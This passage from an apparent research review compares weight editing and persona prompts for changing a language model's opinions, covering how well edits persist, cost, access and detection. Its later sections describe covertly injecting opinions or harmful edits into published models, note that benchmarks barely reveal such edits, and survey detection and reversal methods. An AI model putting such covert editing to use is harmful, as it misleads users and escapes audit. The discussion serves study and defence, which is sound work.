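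Weight edits do not reliably withstand pushback. The ROME and FT-M edits to politicians' stances collapsed in Llama after two objections, and PALETTE's personality edits limited the effect of an opposing prompt but may not have kept the edited trait dominant. Huang and colleagues' ten-turn result is consistent with this because their conversations were about other topics. Objections usually mention the old answer, and Xie and colleagues found that mentioning it can bring it back in an edited model. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, false facts taught by training on thousands of varied documents held up better under argument.

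### Further edits

After someone edits a model's opinion on sugar taxes, later edits on other topics can damage that change. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli measured this effect in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They edited four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one fact at a time. No subject appeared twice in a set, so no edit directly contradicted another.

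With ROME, the damage came in two phases. At first, nearly every new edit worked, but the model gradually lost earlier edits, its answers about neighbouring subjects got worse, and its scores on ordinary language tasks declined. Then a single edit made the model lose almost all the earlier edits and fail at the language tasks, and it soon stopped accepting new edits. That disabling edit came after as few as 100 edits in some sets and as many as 1,000 in others. MEMIT went through the same two phases.

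A disabling edit left the layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as a normal edit did, so an editor could look for disabling edits by measuring how large each change is before keeping it. This check would not prevent the gradual phase, which is more relevant to opinions because few people would install hundreds of opinions.

Later methods delay the collapse, but the papers describing them explain it differently. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes it to distortion of the weight matrix's dominant directions, which support the model's general abilities. Its method removes the parts of each update that interfere with those directions. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that early edits made later ones more stable in methods with a step called lifelong normalisation, and that removing this step caused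 immediate collapse. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and gives examples of early and recent edits that still worked in Llama-3-8B after 20,000 edits.

Liu and colleagues avoid the loss by making each new edit take account of all the earlier ones. With equal weight on every edit, their update for a MEMIT-style edit simplifies to

W' = W + (v − Wk) · kᵀA⁻¹

W is the matrix after the earlier edits, and W' is the matrix after the new one. A is MEMIT's C₀ plus the sum of kkᵀ over all edits, including the new one. The editor has to store A between edits, but not each edit's key and value. Because A grows with each edit, the update changes the matrix less in directions that earlier edits already use.

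This protection makes an edit harder to reverse. In the toy case with two-entry keys, suppose one edit maps the key (1, 0) to (0, 1) and a later edit maps it back to (1, 0). ROME would restore the original output exactly. With C₀ as the identity matrix, Liu and colleagues' rule gives (0.5, 0.5) after the first edit and about (0.67, 0.33) after the second, because it gives both edits equal weight regardless of their order. An editor who changed their mind about sugar taxes would need to remove the first edit from the calculation as well as add the second.

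The number of edits a model can take also depends on the test. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies edits that share a subject and scores how well the edited model follows instructions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's method scored 67.3% after 20 edits but 59.2% after 40. On Qwen2.5-7B, it still scored 64.9% after 40. Opinions edited through the word "I" also share a subject, so this test is closer to their case than tests in which every fact has a different subject.

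### Further training

Developers often fine-tune a model for a particular task after editing it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether edits survive fine-tuning in 254 combinations of model, editing method and training method. They made between 100 and 10,000 factual edits to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the model on common-sense reasoning or on multi-step questions, using data that were not designed to undo the edits.

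The table shows the success rate of 100 zsRE edits before and after training on common-sense reasoning.

| Model and editing method | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 67.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
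| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |

Most edits survived LoRA fine-tuning, but the losses were large considering that the training was on an unrelated subject. Full fine-tuning had almost no effect on GPT-J's edits but removed most of Llama 2's. Unedited models can answer some zsRE questions correctly, so the lowest scores may mean that almost none of the edits remained.

Later training generally erased AlphaEdit's edits more easily than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of how AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge, which is by putting its edits in little-used directions. Later training can change those directions without making the model worse at its new task.

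Measurements of hidden states suggest a more general cause. Fine-tuning changed these states much more than editing did, and in a nearly unrelated direction. Edits that later disappeared had also changed the hidden states less than edits that survived.

Fine-tuning that erases an edit does not always restore the original answer. In one example, an edit changed a man's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. In the examples the researchers examined by hand, edits with common target words, such as "English" and "piano", tended to survive, while those with rare ones, such as "Lecanorales" (an order of fungi), tended to disappear. Because "yes" is a common word, an opinion edit that targets it might be more likely to survive, but a few examples are weak evidence.

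Training only some layers gave less consistent results. In Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, the success rate was 96% before training, 98% after training every layer, 66% after training only the edited layers, and 72% after training only the others. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training fewer layers removes more edits, but in their main results for the same model, method and number of edits, training reduced success from 100% to between 48% and 66%. The drop to 72% does show that leaving the edited layers alone does not protect an edit, since later layers still turn the edited layers' output into an answer.

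These edits all changed facts rather than opinions, and the training data was unrelated to those facts. Training a model to avoid taking sides on politics would directly counter an edit to its opinion on sugar taxes, so that edit would probably be at greater risk of being undone.

### A new model version

An edit does not carry over when a developer replaces the model with a new version. An editor has to calculate it again, because the key, the target value and the matrix C all come from the old model's hidden states. The same method may also fail on the new model, as AlphaEdit did on Phi-3 and Gemma-2.

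A persona prompt is text, so a user can copy it to the new model unchanged, but it may not have the same effect there. For example, Hwang and colleagues' prompt for the Thinking trait strengthened that trait in Mistral-7B but weakened it in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Users therefore need to retest a prompt when they move it to a new model.

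## Which works better when the two are tested side by side?

Few studies have compared weight edits and prompts on opinions under the same conditions. In an early study, prompts changed the opinions a model wrote far more than a weight edit did. In a newer study, an edited model and a prompted model predicted people's survey answers almost equally well, and combining the two methods worked slightly better. These results are hard to reconcile because the studies measured different things and the newer study's edit contained far more information than its prompts.

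### Personality traits in opinions on 2,000 topics

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, tried to make a model show a chosen personality trait when it gave its opinion of a topic, such as the French town of Arras. Their benchmark, PersonalityEdit, has 2,000 topics and three traits: extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). GPT-4 wrote an average of nine opinions per topic. An extraverted opinion of Arras recommends it for its history and culture, while a neurotic one remarks that even beautiful places do not always bring happiness. The team checked the opinions on 200 topics by hand and trained a classifier on the good ones. The classifier then filtered the remaining opinions and later judged the models' answers.

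This task is closer to editing an opinion than PALETTE's is, because each edit concerns one topic and should leave other topics unchanged. But a personality trait affects the tone of an opinion more than its content. For example, an extravert and an agreeable person might both recommend Arras, but in different tones.

Mao and colleagues compared MEND and SERAC with a plain prompt and with IKE, which adds worked examples to the prompt. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-chat. A higher edit score is better, as is a lower drawdown, which measures how much the model's predictions on other topics change.

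| Method | Edit score | Drawdown | Generated answers showing the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 48.6 | 0.79 | 29.8% |
| SERAC | 51.7 | 0.22 | – |
| Plain prompt | 35.3 | 23.8 | 68.5% |
| IKE | 45.8 | 14.1 | 72.0% |

MEND's 29.8% is no better than guessing, which would give about 33% with three equally common traits. The figure also overstates MEND's performance, because the team removed its incoherent answers before scoring the rest. SERAC has no figure in the last column because it could not write fluent text. The low drawdown of both methods is therefore weak evidence of precision, since a method that barely changes the model's opinion of Coldplay will probably not change its opinion of Arras either.

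The prompts' drawdown is probably high because an instruction to sound anxious applies to every topic, which is a general problem with persona prompts. Including worked examples, as IKE does, reduced drawdown by 41% to 78% compared with the plain prompt across the four models tested with both, and the trait appeared in more of the answers.

The advantage of prompts also depended on the model. On GPT-J, which was not trained as a chatbot, the trait appeared in 35.5% of answers with MEND, 34.5% with the plain prompt and 39.3% with IKE, all close to chance. Prompts did much better only on the Llama chat models, which were trained to follow instructions.

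### Why the two kinds of score disagree

In the table, the plain prompt has the worst edit score but more than twice MEND's success rate in generated text (the last column). The edit score depends on the probability a model assigns to opinions GPT-4 wrote in advance, while the success rate depends on what the model writes itself.

Mao and colleagues took their edit score from Mitchell and colleagues' ConvSent tests. It multiplies the model's preference for the wanted texts by a penalty for making those texts less probable. Suppose a model starts with an average log probability of −2 per token for both the neurotic and the other opinions. A prompt then makes it write in a very different style, so GPT-4's neurotic opinions fall to −3 and the others to −3.5. The neurotic opinions are now more probable than the others, so the preference term is σ(0.5) = 0.62. But the penalty is exp(−1) = 0.37,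 so the score is only 0.23, compared with 0.5 for a method that changed nothing.

A prompt can therefore produce convincingly neurotic opinions and still score worse than no change, because the model expresses the trait in its own words. This may be why the plain prompt scored 35.3, although Mao and colleagues do not report the two quantities separately.

MEND and SERAC, by contrast, have the advantage in raising the probability of prewritten opinions because, as Mao and colleagues point out, their training works directly on those probabilities. Raising the probability of a particular text does not ensure that the model will write anything like it. When the model scores a prewritten opinion, it predicts each word from the correct words before it. But when it writes its own answer, it continues from its own earlier words, so one odd choice can lead to another until the answer makes no sense.

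Generated text is the better guide for controlling opinions because it is what users read. But this evidence for prompts is old and does not cover ROME or AlphaEdit.

Prompts also did better in a more recent study, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares a researcher with the earlier work. It compared prompts with activation steering, which adds numbers to the hidden states while the model runs, and did not test weight edits. The tests covered personality, sentiment and language style in three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. GPT-4.1 mini rated the generated text from 0 to 4 for the wanted trait, for fluency and for how well it followed the user's request. On Gemma-2-9B, the combined score was 3.12 for a prompt with three examples, 2.56 for the best steering method and 0.81 for no intervention.

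The best steering method sometimes produced the trait as strongly as a prompt did. When Llama-3.1-8B had to express a personality trait in a particular way, steering scored 3.48 for the trait itself and the prompt scored 3.38. When the score also covered fluency and how well the answer met the user's request, the prompt scored 3.55 and steering 3.29. Prompts did better partly because they did less harm to the rest of the answer.

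### Thirty people with 200 answers each

*PERSONAEDIT* is the closest comparison of a locate-then-edit method with persona prompts. Huang and colleagues measured how well each method made Llama 3.1 8B give the same OpinionQA answers as a particular person, not how well it installed one chosen opinion. Their 30 respondents had all taken part in 15 rounds of surveys. The unedited model predicted answers well for ten of them, moderately well for ten, and badly for ten.

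For each person, the team set aside 300 answers as a source of edits and tested the model on the rest. They grouped the 300 questions into 18 clusters by the model's hidden state at the last token of each question's subject. They chose 200 answers, taking those nearest the centre of each cluster, and wrote them into the weights with AlphaEdit.

The table shows the percentage of unseen questions on which each model gave the same answer as the person. All the GPT-5.4 results come from prompts alone.

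| Information in the prompt | Llama, unedited | Llama, edited | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 44.7 | 43.9 | 37.6 |
| Demographic facts | 41.4 | 45.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 |
| Three retrieved answers | 43.0 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Both | 44.6 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 51.5 |

The edit alone predicted people's answers about as accurately as the fullest prompt, with no significant difference between them (44.7% against 44.6%, p = 0.94). Adding both kinds of prompt to the edited model raised accuracy to 47.0%, a significant improvement over the same prompts without the edit. GPT-5.4 with prompts alone was still more accurate than the edited model, so the choice of model mattered more for this task than the choice between editing and prompting.

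The edits changed the model's answers to the edited questions much more than its answers to new ones. The edited Llama gave the person's answer to 88.7% of the questions used for the edits and 64.6% of rephrased versions, up from about 40% on each. On new questions, accuracy rose by only 11.3 points. In a similar run, MEMIT did about as well as AlphaEdit on the edited questions, but ROME left accuracy at 39.3%, compared with 39.7% before editing.

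### How much of the gain is personal?

GPT-5.4 mini matched 43.9% of people's answers without being given any information about those people, almost as many as the edited Llama matched. A model can evidently do that well by using general patterns in how Americans answer surveys. Some of the edited Llama's improvement could also come from such patterns, because 200 answers from one person also contain information about what people in general think.

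The edits could also have taught Llama how to answer in the right format. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if they could match the model's output to the text of the right option. They partly blame this requirement for the low score of 34.5% for FERMI, a method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, because Llama sometimes responded to FERMI's prompts with long free-form replies instead of choosing an option. If the unedited Llama also wrote such replies, inserting 200 option texts into its weights would raise its score without teaching it anything about the person.

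A separate test gives some support to these explanations. For ten respondents, the team edited 120 answers on a single topic into the model, then asked it about that topic and others.

| Questions | Average change in accuracy | Respondents who improved |
|---|---|---|
| The 120 edited questions | +49.6 points | 10 of 10 |
| Unseen questions on the same topic | +1.6 points | 3 of 10 |
| Unseen questions on other topics | +3.5 points | 9 of 10 |

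If the model had learned a person's views on guns, for example, it should have improved most on other questions about guns. Changes on same-topic questions ranged from −11.8 to +22.6 points, so their average is too noisy to show whether the model improved there at all, or whether it improved less than on other topics. The gain on other topics was small and fairly consistent. The paper's per-person results give slightly different averages, −0.5 points on the same topic and +2.3 on other topics, but show the same pattern. These results fit the model having learned general lessons about format or common answers, which would help on every topic.

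Huang and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to edits spreading between questions with similar hidden states, a similarity that topic labels do not capture. The shift rule for locate-then-edit methods also predicts such spread, so both explanations could be partly right. But the direct evidence from Huang and colleagues is modest. With 20 edits, choosing answers by cluster gave 38.2% accuracy, compared with 37.6% for choosing at random.

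Editing in a different person's answers and measuring how much of the improvement remains would help separate personal gains from general ones. *PERSONAEDIT* does not report this control, but two studies of other ways to store a user's history in weights show why it matters.

In *ProTTT*, Park, Bhang and colleagues (2026) tested P2P, which uses a trained network to generate a set of LoRA weights for each user. One task was to predict which replies would change a person's mind on Reddit's Change My View forum. P2P scored 0.570 with the user's information and 0.571 with an empty profile, so its improvement over the original model did not come from information about the user.

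In contrast, Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2025), in *PRIME*, found signs on the same forum that their method's performance depends on the individual user's history. Performance fell when they replaced that history with another user's. It fell most when the other user seemed similar, perhaps because the model then confidently applied the wrong preferences.

### More exact answers, larger errors

Every wrong answer lowers accuracy equally, even though "somewhat favour" is a better guess than "strongly oppose" for someone who strongly favours a policy. For questions with ordered options, Huang and colleagues also measured how many steps the model's answer was from the person's. They averaged this distance separately for each true answer and then averaged the results, so a person's rare answers count as much as their common ones.

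| Method | Exact answers | Average error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Llama | 35.5% | 1.073 |
| Demographic facts in the prompt | 38.5% | 1.095 |
| Three retrieved answers in the prompt | 41.5% | 1.084 |
| Both in the prompt | 42.5% | 1.107 |
| Edited Llama | 43.0% | 1.067 |
| Edited Llama with both in the prompt | 45.0% | 1.073 |

The demographic persona produced more exactly correct answers than the unedited model but also a larger average error, which can happen if its wrong answers are further off. For example, a model that gets three of ten questions right and misses the others by one step has a simple average error of 0.7 steps. One that gets four right and misses the others by two steps has an average error of 1.2 steps.

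Another possible explanation is the way the team averaged the errors, which gives unusual answers extra weight. A persona may pull the model's answers towards what is typical of the person's group. The model would then match the person exactly more often on questions where they are typical, but make larger errors where they are not. This would fit the earlier evidence that personas produce stereotypes, but we cannot tell from the published averages which explanation is correct.

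The persona's effect was also small. It increased the average error by about a fiftieth of a step, but its answers were slightly better than the unedited model's on another measure of closeness. The edit had the lowest average error, but its advantage over the fullest prompt was not quite statistically significant in a comparison across respondents (p = 0.073).

### Two hundred answers against three

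In *PERSONAEDIT*, the edit used 200 of a person's answers, while each retrieval prompt included three answers and the persona prompt included only demographic facts, such as gender, age and income. A difference in results could therefore come from the amount of information or from whether it was in the weights or the prompt.

The weight edit needed far more answers than the prompt to reach similar accuracy. With three retrieved answers in the prompt, accuracy was 43.0%. Editing 20 answers into the weights gave 38.2%, 120 gave 42.6%, and 200 gave higher accuracy than the prompt.

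However, that way of counting is unfair to the edit because the search could pick a different three answers for each question, so over 700 questions the prompts may have drawn on much of the person's history. Three relevant answers can also be more useful than a larger number of random ones. In *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (2023), a prompt with the three most relevant opinions did as well as one with a person's demographic details, ideology and 16 random opinions.

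Earlier comparisons also gave the competing methods unequal information. *On the steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (2023) steered models with a learned list of numbers that summarised a person's overall opinions, while the competing prompts contained 13 demographic traits or five past answers. The learned summary improved accuracy by 57% to 77% over the best prompt, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the additional opinions.

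### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair comparison would use the same information in both places. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) sets out this comparison formally for prompts and fine-tuning. In simplified notation, let D be a set of information, Q a new question and θ the model's original weights. The two quantities to compare are

prompt: P(answer | D, Q; θ)

edit: P(answer | Q; θ(D))

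where θ(D) stands for the weights after someone has written D into them. For the survey task, D could be the same 200 answers in every condition.

| Condition | Added to the weights | Added to the prompt | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Nothing | How well the model does without help |
| Prompt | Nothing | 200 answers | The effect of reading the answers |
| Edit | 200 answers | Nothing | The effect of storing the answers |
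| Both | 200 answers | The same 200 answers | Whether repeating the same information helps |
| Wrong person | Another person's answers, or nothing | Nothing, or another person's answers | How much of each gain is general |

Researchers could repeat the test with three and 20 answers to see whether the better method changes with the amount of information. A prompt with 200 answers is practical, since *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) uses survey transcripts with about 400 answers per person.

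For a single opinion, D would be a short statement, such as one that supports a sugar tax and gives two reasons. It would go into the prompt of one copy of the model and the weights of another. Both copies would answer the same questions testing efficacy, generalisation, locality and persistence, and a judge would score their free-text answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

Several recent studies use a similar design, but not to test opinion edits. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In one test, the model learned descriptions of fictional celebrities with the name first, then had to pick the name that matched a description. It was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt and almost always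 wrong after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did about as well as the prompt once the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from the facts. An opinion edit might likewise need examples of what the opinion implies.

Park and colleagues put a user's full history either in the prompt or in a small set of extra weights. They used Qwen3-0.6B, which is much smaller than the models in most editing studies. In the table, a score of 0.5 for persuasive replies is no better than guessing.

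| Method | Predicting persuasive replies (higher is better) | Error in predicting product ratings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No user history | 0.466 | 2.10 |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.475 | 0.89 |
| LoRA trained on the history | 0.524 | 1.80 |
| ProTTT | 0.624 | 0.77 |

The prompt did much better than LoRA on product ratings, but it did no better than guessing on persuasive replies, where LoRA was slightly better. Park and colleagues' method, ProTTT, did best on both tasks, but it had extra training in turning histories into user profiles. With that training alone and no history from the user, the score for persuasive replies was 0.518 and the rating error was 1.35.

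In *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, Huang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *PERSONAEDIT*, gave the prompt and the edit nearly the same information, a single user preference. Editing did far better than prompting on direct questions such as "What's my hobby?" But the edits trained the model to produce a short target such as "cycling", and the first step in scoring was to check whether the answer contained that target. This favours the edited model over a prompted one that expresses the same preference in other words.

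Slocum and colleagues compared prompts, AlphaEdit and document training. They also started every method from the same account of each claim, but they studied facts rather than opinions. None of these studies compares a locate-then-edit change with a prompt containing the same opinions.

### Why combining the two helped

In *PERSONAEDIT*, the edit helped less as the prompt became more informative. It raised accuracy by 11.3 points with no personal information in the prompt, 4.0 with demographic facts, 2.7 with three retrieved answers and 2.4 with both. If the separate gains from the edit and the fullest prompt had simply added together, accuracy would have reached about 56%. It reached 47%, so most of their benefits overlapped.

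Part of this overlap could come from a general effect. For example, either method might teach Llama to choose one of the listed options, and using both would not add that gain twice. If so, the remaining 2.4 points may be a better estimate of what the stored answers add to a good prompt than the edit's headline gain of 11.3 points.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the edit and the prompt carry complementary information, but the gains suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Demographic facts, which were new to the edited model, added 0.7 points. Retrieved answers added 1.1, although many of them were probably among the 200 already in the weights. A retrieved answer may help by drawing the model's attention to relevant stored views, much as a one-sentence reminder helped prompted models use a preference they had already read. The difference between 0.7 and 1.1 is too small to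 settle this.

Combining methods does not always help. Zhang and colleagues trained a LoRA on each forum user's history and also put the user's three most recent discussions in the prompt. The table shows an average score (higher is better) for ranking the reply that changed the user's mind.

| Model | No history | Prompt only | LoRA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 28.9 |
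| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 26.9 | 31.2 | 32.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 25.6 | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9 | 25.5 | 30.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.2 | 30.7 | 37.2 | 37.7 |
| Phi-4 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 31.1 | 32.6 |

Adding the prompt to the LoRA improved the score for four models and lowered it for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the only two models that the prompt also made worse when used alone. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is a reason to test a prompt by itself before adding it to an edited model.

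Changing the weights can also make a model respond less well to prompts. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that prompts became slightly worse at steering models towards different groups' views after the models were fine-tuned on answers to survey questions about religion. But prompts still improved the edited Llama in *PERSONAEDIT*, and in Hwang and colleagues' personality tests, the edit and the prompt together gave the highest score for every trait. In both of these studies, the prompt and the edit pushed in the same direction, so neither shows how well a prompt could steer an edited model towards a different view.

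## What do access, cost and visibility favour?

Anyone who can type into a chatbot can use a persona prompt, but editing weights requires a copy of them. Many people and companies can therefore only use persona prompts, regardless of which method is more accurate or persistent. Cost and visibility matter more to those who could use either method. Visibility also affects how easily someone could change a model's opinions without its users knowing.

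### Who can use each method

| Person | Weight edit | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Yes | Yes |
| Company building a product on another firm's closed model | No, though some developers sell fine-tuning as a service | Yes, in the standing instructions |
| User of a chatbot | No | Only in their own messages and settings |
| Anyone who downloads an open model | Yes | Yes, on their own copy |
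| Someone who publishes an altered open model | Yes | No control over what later users write |

The last row shows why a weight edit would suit someone who wants to spread an opinion covertly. Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot control the prompts other people write. But a company that runs its own chatbot writes the standing instructions for every conversation.

Prompts also work only if the model follows them. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang and colleagues tested in-context edits on 20 leading models of early 2025. The prompts were much better at steering models towards good behaviour than towards harmful behaviour. The harmful prompts worked less well on Claude 3.7, o1 and o3 than on the older Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. On the open-weight models in the same study, weight edits with ROME and FT-M worked well for both good and harmful behaviour. Refusals are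 probably a smaller obstacle for ordinary opinions, since few models would treat support for a sugar tax as harmful.

### What each costs and how to undo it

A single edit is quick. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* reports that, on graphics cards few individuals own, an edit took an average of 0.2 seconds with FT-M, 2.0 with ROME and 13.6 with LoRA. Checking what else the edit changed takes much longer.

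An edit can also take little storage. In Llama 3 8B, the matrix that ROME changes has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 59 million numbers. Because the update is a column multiplied by a row, an editor can store it as 18,432 numbers, or about 37 kilobytes at two bytes each. A full copy of the model takes about 16 gigabytes. A company that gave every user a different edit would therefore store one copy of the model and a small update for each user. It would still have to apply the right update to each request, which complicates the usual practice of running many users' requests together through the same weights.

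A prompt needs no preparation, but the model has to process it with every request. A persona of 60 tokens adds 60 million tokens over a million requests, and an IKE prompt of 959 tokens adds about 16 times as much. Companies can reduce this processing by saving the calculations for an opening that many requests share. This helps most when all users get the same persona and least when each has a long prompt of their own.

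Deleting a prompt removes it from every later conversation. Undoing an edit is just as simple if the editor kept the original weights. Without them, the editor can subtract the stored update, but this can disrupt later edits. Suppose edit A changes the matrix by Δ, and edit B then makes the key k return v. ROME calculates B from weights that already include A, so subtracting Δ afterwards makes k return v − Δk. If the two edits' keys overlap, B then misses its target. The editor also cannot recall copies of the edited model that other people have already downloaded.

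A prompt is therefore easier to try, correct and remove than an edit when changing one opinion in one product. An edit saves more when it replaces the same long prompt across a very large number of requests.

### Grok's prompt and Perplexity's retrained model

Two cases from 2025 show how companies have changed what their models say on political topics.

In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, started raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around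 the clock.

The change affected a large public service at once, which shows how much power a prompt gives to whoever controls it. It also spilled over into unrelated conversations, which exposed it. If Grok had raised the topic only when users asked about South Africa, they might have taken much longer to notice. Once xAI investigated, it could identify the altered text and when it was changed.

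Perplexity, an AI search company, changed a model's weights instead. The Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 often avoided topics that the Chinese government censors, or repeated the official position on them. In February 2025 Perplexity released a modified version called R1 1776. According to its announcement, experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained the model to answer them factually. Perplexity tested the result on more than 1,000 examples and reported that the training had not harmed the model's reasoning.

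Perplexity made R1 1776 by fine-tuning a model of 671 billion weights on thousands of examples, not by a localised edit, so the case is no evidence that ROME or AlphaEdit would work at that scale. Perplexity changed the model's political answers openly, announcing its purpose and publishing the weights. DeepSeek had already published the original, so anyone with enough computing power can compare the two models or go back to the old one. Users still depend on Perplexity's judgement of which answers are factual, but they can test that judgement.

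### Finding an edit without a text to read

Outsiders often cannot see a product's prompt or an edit to its model's weights. But a prompt is text that the company can publish, an employee can leak, a log can record, and the model may repeat when a user asks. An edit produces no comparable text. An investigator who has the original weights can compare them with the edited ones to see which matrices changed. A ROME edit would stand out as a rank-one change to a single matrix. Without the original weights, the investigator can examine only the edited weights or the model's answers.

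Ordinary benchmarks are little help in detecting edits. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a single harmful edit to Llama3-8B changed the average score on each of four knowledge and reasoning tests by less than 1.5 percentage points. The scores also did not distinguish harmful edits from edits that corrected mistakes.

Early detectors examined one suspect fact at a time. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) reports that classifiers could reliably recognise edited facts from a model's hidden states and output probabilities, in tests with two models and four editing methods. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, argues that such a detector needs training examples and a list of facts to check, and that edits made by some trained editing methods remain hard to detect. Someone looking for a hidden opinion would have to guess the topic first.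 *The Tokens Remember* (2026) also starts from a prompt about a particular fact, and aims to detect a change and reconstruct what it replaced.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracing method that needs no list. The method replaces the usual question with five meaningless tokens and trains part of the model to produce the edit's target answer from the edited matrix alone. The researchers trained it on 600 matrices, each containing one CounterFact edit, and tested it on new ones.

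To reverse an edit, they split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here each σ is the size of a piece, and each u and v is a list of numbers that gives its direction. ROME's update tends to appear among the largest pieces because it has to make the new answer very prominent. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the update, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. Removing the largest 11 to 15 pieces worked best for reversing edits.

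| Model, edited with ROME | Target answer identified from the weights | Original answer restored | Edited answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Both methods did best on the oldest model and worst on Qwen2.5-7B. After reversal, Qwen still output Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. The reversal scores are also based on only the next token. On a broader measure, reversal reduced the average divergence between Llama's predictions and the unedited model's from 10.07 to 0.60, where zero is a perfect match. The reversed Llama did about as well as the edited one on six general tests.

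These results may not carry over well to opinions. Recovering the target "Paris" gives an investigator a useful clue, but recovering "yes" or "supports" doesn't reveal what the model now supports. Removing the largest pieces might undo the edit even if the investigator can't identify it, but Youssef and colleagues tested this only on facts. Fine-tuning on many examples, as with R1 1776, would also be harder to isolate because it need not leave a single dominant rank-one change.

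Detecting whether someone has edited a model is a different problem. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 of the largest pieces and counted how many different continuations each model wrote for the same passage. Llama 3 8B wrote an average of 1.84 different continuations after an edit and 1.36 without one. These averages do not establish how often the test would misclassify an unedited model as edited.

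Current language models can sometimes pick out altered weights, but they cannot yet explain them. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether models could tell from the weights which of two adapters (small sets of added weights) made a small language model lie or run a scam. Without running any code, Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 pairs, where guessing would give about 16. Qwen3.8-27B picked it in 14. No model could describe the malicious behaviour or find what triggered it.

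Hidden prompts can also be hard to detect. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) studies how to detect an editing prompt that someone has secretly added to a user's question, and how to restore the original answer. But the added text exists somewhere in the system, so the system's operator can look for it.

### What misuse studies found

Chen and colleagues used ROME, fine-tuning and a plain prompt to introduce false claims and biased statements to five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These models are now outdated. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer to questions about widely understood facts, such as what vaccines contain.

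| Model | ROME | Fine-tuning | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90% | 88% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 85% | 29% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 73% | 35% | 95% |
| Alpaca-7B | 45% | 78% | 94% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 71% | 97% |

The prompt did best on every model except Llama3-8B, so anyone who controlled the input would usually not have needed to edit the weights. The edits' side effects were more worrying. In Llama3-8B, one biased statement about gender also increased biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation. ROME and fine-tuning raised this general bias much more than the prompt did.

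Huang and colleagues' 2025 moral edits spread in a similar way, with good or bad effects depending on the edit. Judgements about justice and virtue were easier to change than judgements about duties. The team tested no defences and planned to give the full benchmark only to vetted researchers.

An edit that spreads to related topics is more harmful but can also be easier to notice. An auditor who never asks about a sugar tax might still find odd answers about related taxes. An edit that changed only one opinion would be harder to find, but current methods are rarely that precise.

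### How far would a hidden opinion move people?

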